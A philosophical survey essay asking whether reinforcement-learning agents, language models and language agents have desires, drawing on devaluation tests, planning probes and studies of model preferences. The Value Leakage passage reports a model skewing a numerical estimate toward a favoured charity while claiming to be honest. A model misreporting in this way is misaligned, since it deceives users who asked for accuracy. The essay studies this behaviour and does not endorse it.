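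Butlin starts with AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on labelled photographs to sort them into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activation comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training preserves the weights through which that pattern leads to the output "panda". So AlexNet, like the bird that learned to peck at red pellets, meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. Butlin concludes that meeting these conditions isn't enough for agency, and compares AlexNet to a heart, which has a function but no goals.

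Butlin holds that AlexNet is not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. The label it gives one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each action affects the next situation. For example, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the score had to learn moves that earned no points themselves but made it possible to score later. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs because of what they contribute over a whole episode of interaction.

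On Butlin's account, agency depends on history. Suppose engineers record what the Atari player does in every situation, then train a second network on labelled examples to copy it. The two networks make the same moves, but Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because only its training was sensitive to the outcomes of moves. He accepts that Swampman wouldn't be an agent at first either. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. That definition seems to exclude an Atari player that stores the values of moves without predicting their results, but it could include Swampman.

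### Where the desire would be

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons. R-Max, an algorithm from 2002, is a simple example. It keeps one table of what each action leads to in each situation, and another of how much reward each situation brings. To choose an action, it calculates the total expected reward of each sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action in the sequence with the highest total. The first table resembles a set of means-end beliefs, and the second resembles a set of desires.

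Suppose an agent of this kind faces two doors. The left door leads to a gem worth 10 four times in five, and the right door always leads to a coin worth 5. The agent calculates

left: 0.8 × 10 = 8
right: 1 × 5 = 5,

and opens the left door. The game's designers then make gems worthless, and the agent discovers this by picking up a gem somewhere else. To pass the devaluation test, which psychologists gave to rats by spoiling their food, the agent has to change its entry for the worth of a gem and keep its entry for where the left door leads. It then calculates 0 for the left door and opens the right one straight away. An agent that stored only the values 8 and 5 would go on opening the left door for a while, like the model-free rat at its lever.

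An agent trained with reward does not necessarily desire reward. Engineers often freeze a system after training, and it then goes on acting as before without learning from any further reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares the reward signal to a demon that edits an agent's desires until they match the reward. On this account, an agent desires what it has learned to value, and it can value only things that it represents, such as gems. It would want the reward signal itself only if it came to represent and value that signal. Similarly, people who like sweets can learn that eating them produces certain signals in the brain without coming to want those signals.

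This seems right about reward, but it is less clear that the learned value is a desire. The agent's entry for gems was an estimate of the reward they bring, and it became false when the designers changed the game, as a belief would. Nothing in this agent represents reward as a result to bring about, which counts against saying that it has a single permanent desire for reward and beliefs about what brings it. The entry for gems also makes the agent go after them, so it may both describe and direct, like the hen's call in Millikan's example. The best candidate for a desire is a represented outcome together with the value that makes the agent choose it. A predicted outcome alone can't be a desire, since the agent also predicts outcomes that it avoids.

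Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, accepts that such systems have goal-directed control but denies that they therefore act for reasons. A person's brain also predicts results when it works out how to move a hand, but those calculations aren't the person's reasons. Dung holds that reasons must be the system's own. He suggests that a system with beliefs would meet this condition if it could reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, but leaves open whether there are other ways to meet it. Having beliefs and desires, at least, doesn't seem to require such reflection, since rats can pass the devaluation test and presumably never reflect on why they press a lever.

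### Planning without a built-in model

Programmers gave R-Max its two tables. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, whether a network could learn to plan without being given such a model. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement over 250 million moves.

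Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, which suggests that the network used the time to search.

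To test whether the plans guided action, the experimenters built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In 200 of them the agent had to walk the route, and in the other 200 it had to push a box along it. They then added vectors to the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take.

| Route the experimenters changed | Agent solved the level by the long route | Same test with random vectors |
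|---|---|---|
| The agent's own walk | 90.1 to 98.8% | 27.8 to 33.7% |
| The path of a box | 56.2 to 80.6% | 4.1 to 31.5% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The results are good evidence that states concerning later moves control what the agent does now, and weaker evidence that it has a desire. Moving a target would change the agent's plan, but only by giving it new information about where the target is. The experiments do not separate the worth of getting boxes onto targets from the planning. If the designers stopped rewarding the trained agent for getting boxes onto targets, it would presumably keep pushing them until more training changed its weights. The Sokoban agent's goal may be built into a disposition, much as Papineau's fish has its information about how to get food built into one.

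The direction of fit of the decoded states is also unclear. The probes learned to predict what the agent would do, so a state that means *the box goes right from here* looks like a prediction. But adding this state makes the agent push the box right. This fits well with Millikan's account of intentions as states that both guide a person and describe where she will be.

### Describing and valuing together

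In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question whether purposeful behaviour requires describing situations separately from valuing them. Standard reinforcement learning describes an agent's possible situations and then attaches rewards to them. Amir and colleagues propose that the descriptions and the values both arise from the agent's goal. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, which are sequences of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form a single "telic state".

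In their simplified example, someone who only wants to get to the park can treat every route there as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. Her goal determines which differences she represents as well as which routes she prefers.

If this is how minds work, a change in what someone wants may also change how she represents the world, in which case the devaluation test can't change her desire while keeping her beliefs fixed. But a person who no longer wants coffee can still say where the café is, and a rat that presses a lever less because the food it produces has been spoiled must still have the information that the lever produces that food. Amir and colleagues themselves assume, for simplicity, that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and this model looks like a set of beliefs that stays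 the same when the goal changes. Their proposal gives good reason to think that goals affect which distinctions an agent makes, but not that the agent has no information about the world separate from its goals.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models produce one token at a time, but at least one appears to plan some words in advance. In 2025 Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" (components of the model's activations associated with those words) were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended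 its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

This looks like means-end structure, because the model represents an ending and then chooses words that lead to it. Results from other models are mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in larger open models, but not in smaller ones, information about the coming rhyme is concentrated at the line break as well as at the last word of the first line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested whether open models use the information at the line break. The experimenters injected a word there and had the models write the whole next line. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines, but in 1,540 of them it was the first word, and the rhyme never changed to match it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how a model could rhyme without deciding in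 advance. Near the end of the second line, the larger models it examines retrieve the sound they have to match from the end of the first line. So information about a rhyme can be present at the line break without being a plan, and Anthropic's finding may not hold for models in general.

Even a model that chooses its rhyme in advance may have no desire to rhyme. Butlin wouldn't count it as agency if a language model considered which words could follow each candidate word only to predict the next word better. In 2022 he denied that models trained purely on prediction are agents, because their outputs during training don't affect their later inputs. His argument doesn't obviously apply to models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. When such a model works through a problem, each step becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward can depend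 on the result.

### Whether a model's preferences guide what it does

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models repeated choices between pairs of outcomes, from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot. They then assigned each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

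where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 79 per cent of the time. No set of utilities would fit a model that chose erratically, but they fitted the largest models well. Those models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases tested. Larger models also valued a situation more if it was likely to lead to a good outcome, a pattern that disappeared when the experimenters made the probabilities unrealistic. Asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

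The coherence of models' preferences may depend on how researchers ask about them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that the cultural preferences models express vary greatly with the presentation format. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the effect of which option came first by presenting each pair in both orders.

Coherent choices also don't show that a preference motivates anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities, and these rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each prompt said that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome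 either high or low. The prompts in each pair differed only in the promised outcome, whereas the devaluation test keeps the outcome the same and changes its value.

Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. When the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful, the work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for a competition that mentioned no sponsor. The stated outcomes therefore had some effect, which is some evidence against the objection that the models had desires but didn't believe in the sponsor. However, training may have made the models do worse work whenever a prompt mentions harm, whatever they expect to result.

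Other studies also find a gap between stated preferences and actions. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from both questionnaire-style choices and strategic games. The preferences estimated from the games showed less concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than those estimated from the questionnaire-style choices.

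*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Models were asked to estimate, for example, how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate figure but mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side led to the good cause. In one run, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, revised this to 48 million and then 41 million while insisting that it was being honest, and answered 36 million.

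This is closer to a belief working with a desire than anything in the choice experiments. Swapping the two sides of the bet changes which answer leads to the good result, so a model whose estimates follow the swap must be using information about which answer leads there, as well as a preference for that result. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Betley and colleagues don't assume that a model pursues these values in every context, and the null results suggest that it doesn't. The two sets of experiments also used different models. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test any Claude models, which showed some of the clearest biases in the giraffe task.

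Some evidence suggests that internal states underlie such preferences. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a model whose preferences among tasks correlated at 0.94 across repeated runs, and uses linear probes to look for those preferences in its activations. But a comment on *do llms have desires* suggests that when a model reports liking a task, it may be predicting how well it will do. If so, the state would be more like a belief about its own performance than a desire.

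### Language agents

A language agent is a program that combines a language model with a stored text record of the agent's observations, plans and goals. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that such agents have beliefs and desires according to most theories of each. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program recorded what this agent observed, and the language model selected relevant memories and wrote a plan for each day. The agent went round the town inviting every resident and asking what activities they would like.

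Robert Stalnaker held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something, on his view, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. The party planner seems to have both dispositions. Interpretationists such as Dennett should agree, because little connects the agent's many conversations without the goal of a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow some exceptions. For example, if desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, a system without conscious experience has no desires.

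A language agent should also pass the devaluation test easily. If the programmer replaces its goal of throwing a party with the goal of having a quiet week, the agent should stop sending invitations, while its records of who lives where stay the same. The sentences that act as its beliefs are more clearly separate from those that act as its desires than any such states are in a rat.

But the sentence about the party means what it does because English speakers understand it that way, and a reduction has to explain content that doesn't depend on interpreters. One critic of language agents imagined a program that turns each task into its opposite when storing it and back again when retrieving it. The agent would act exactly as before, although its files would list the opposite of everything it was trying to do. The case shows that if the agent has a desire, how the system uses the sentence determines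 the desire's content, whatever the sentence means in English. Success semantics and Millikan's theory could both accept this.

### Whose desire is it?

In 2024 Butlin agreed that many language agents are genuine agents but doubted that they have desires. His earlier account of goals suggests one reason for doubt. It holds that a system gets its goals from past feedback that shaped its behavior, and no feedback shaped the Smallville agent to bring about parties. A programmer typed in the goal, and the same language model would have pursued a different one just as readily. If training gave the model any goal, it was probably a more general one, such as doing what its instructions describe.

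But people also take on goals from others. A waiter who brings soup to table four wants to get it there, even though the customer chose the soup. His desire depends on other desires, such as wanting to keep his job, just as Maya wants to reach the kitchen only because she wants to eat. So a goal that comes from a prompt could still be a desire if something in the system has the same role as the waiter's reasons for doing his job. A general disposition to follow instructions might be enough for Stalnaker, but other theories would require an explanation of what gave that disposition its content.

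A different objection is that the party planner is only a character. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) interprets prediction as inferring the intentions behind a text and then applying them, in effect simulating a possible author. A model might do this without having those intentions, just as a novelist can work out what a jealous character would do without being jealous. But unlike a character in a novel, a language agent's character can have goals that lead to real actions, such as when the agent controls a real email account. A theory that defines desire by its causal role gives no obvious reason to discount those goals.

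The giraffe experiment bears on both objections because the prompt gave the model no character to play and no goal except accuracy. The preference for the good cause therefore seems to have come from the model's training, but it may not have been the model's own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models reasoned that the *user* wanted the money to go to the good cause, so it may have been trying to satisfy a desire it attributed to the user. The helpful assistant that developers train a model to be could also be a character, though one the model plays nearly all the time.

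*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, develops a suggestion from Dennett's late work that a genuine mind has to consist of parts with simpler forms of caring and agency. Complex desires about the world would then have to be built out of simpler ones. Maya's desire for curry might depend on hunger, and her hunger on cells that regulate their own supply of energy, whereas the party planner has only a sentence and a network that responds to it. This would explain why many people feel that such a system doesn't really care about the party. But the simplest forms of caring must consist of parts that don't care about anything, such as molecules, and the proposal would have to explain why such parts can produce caring only in living cells.
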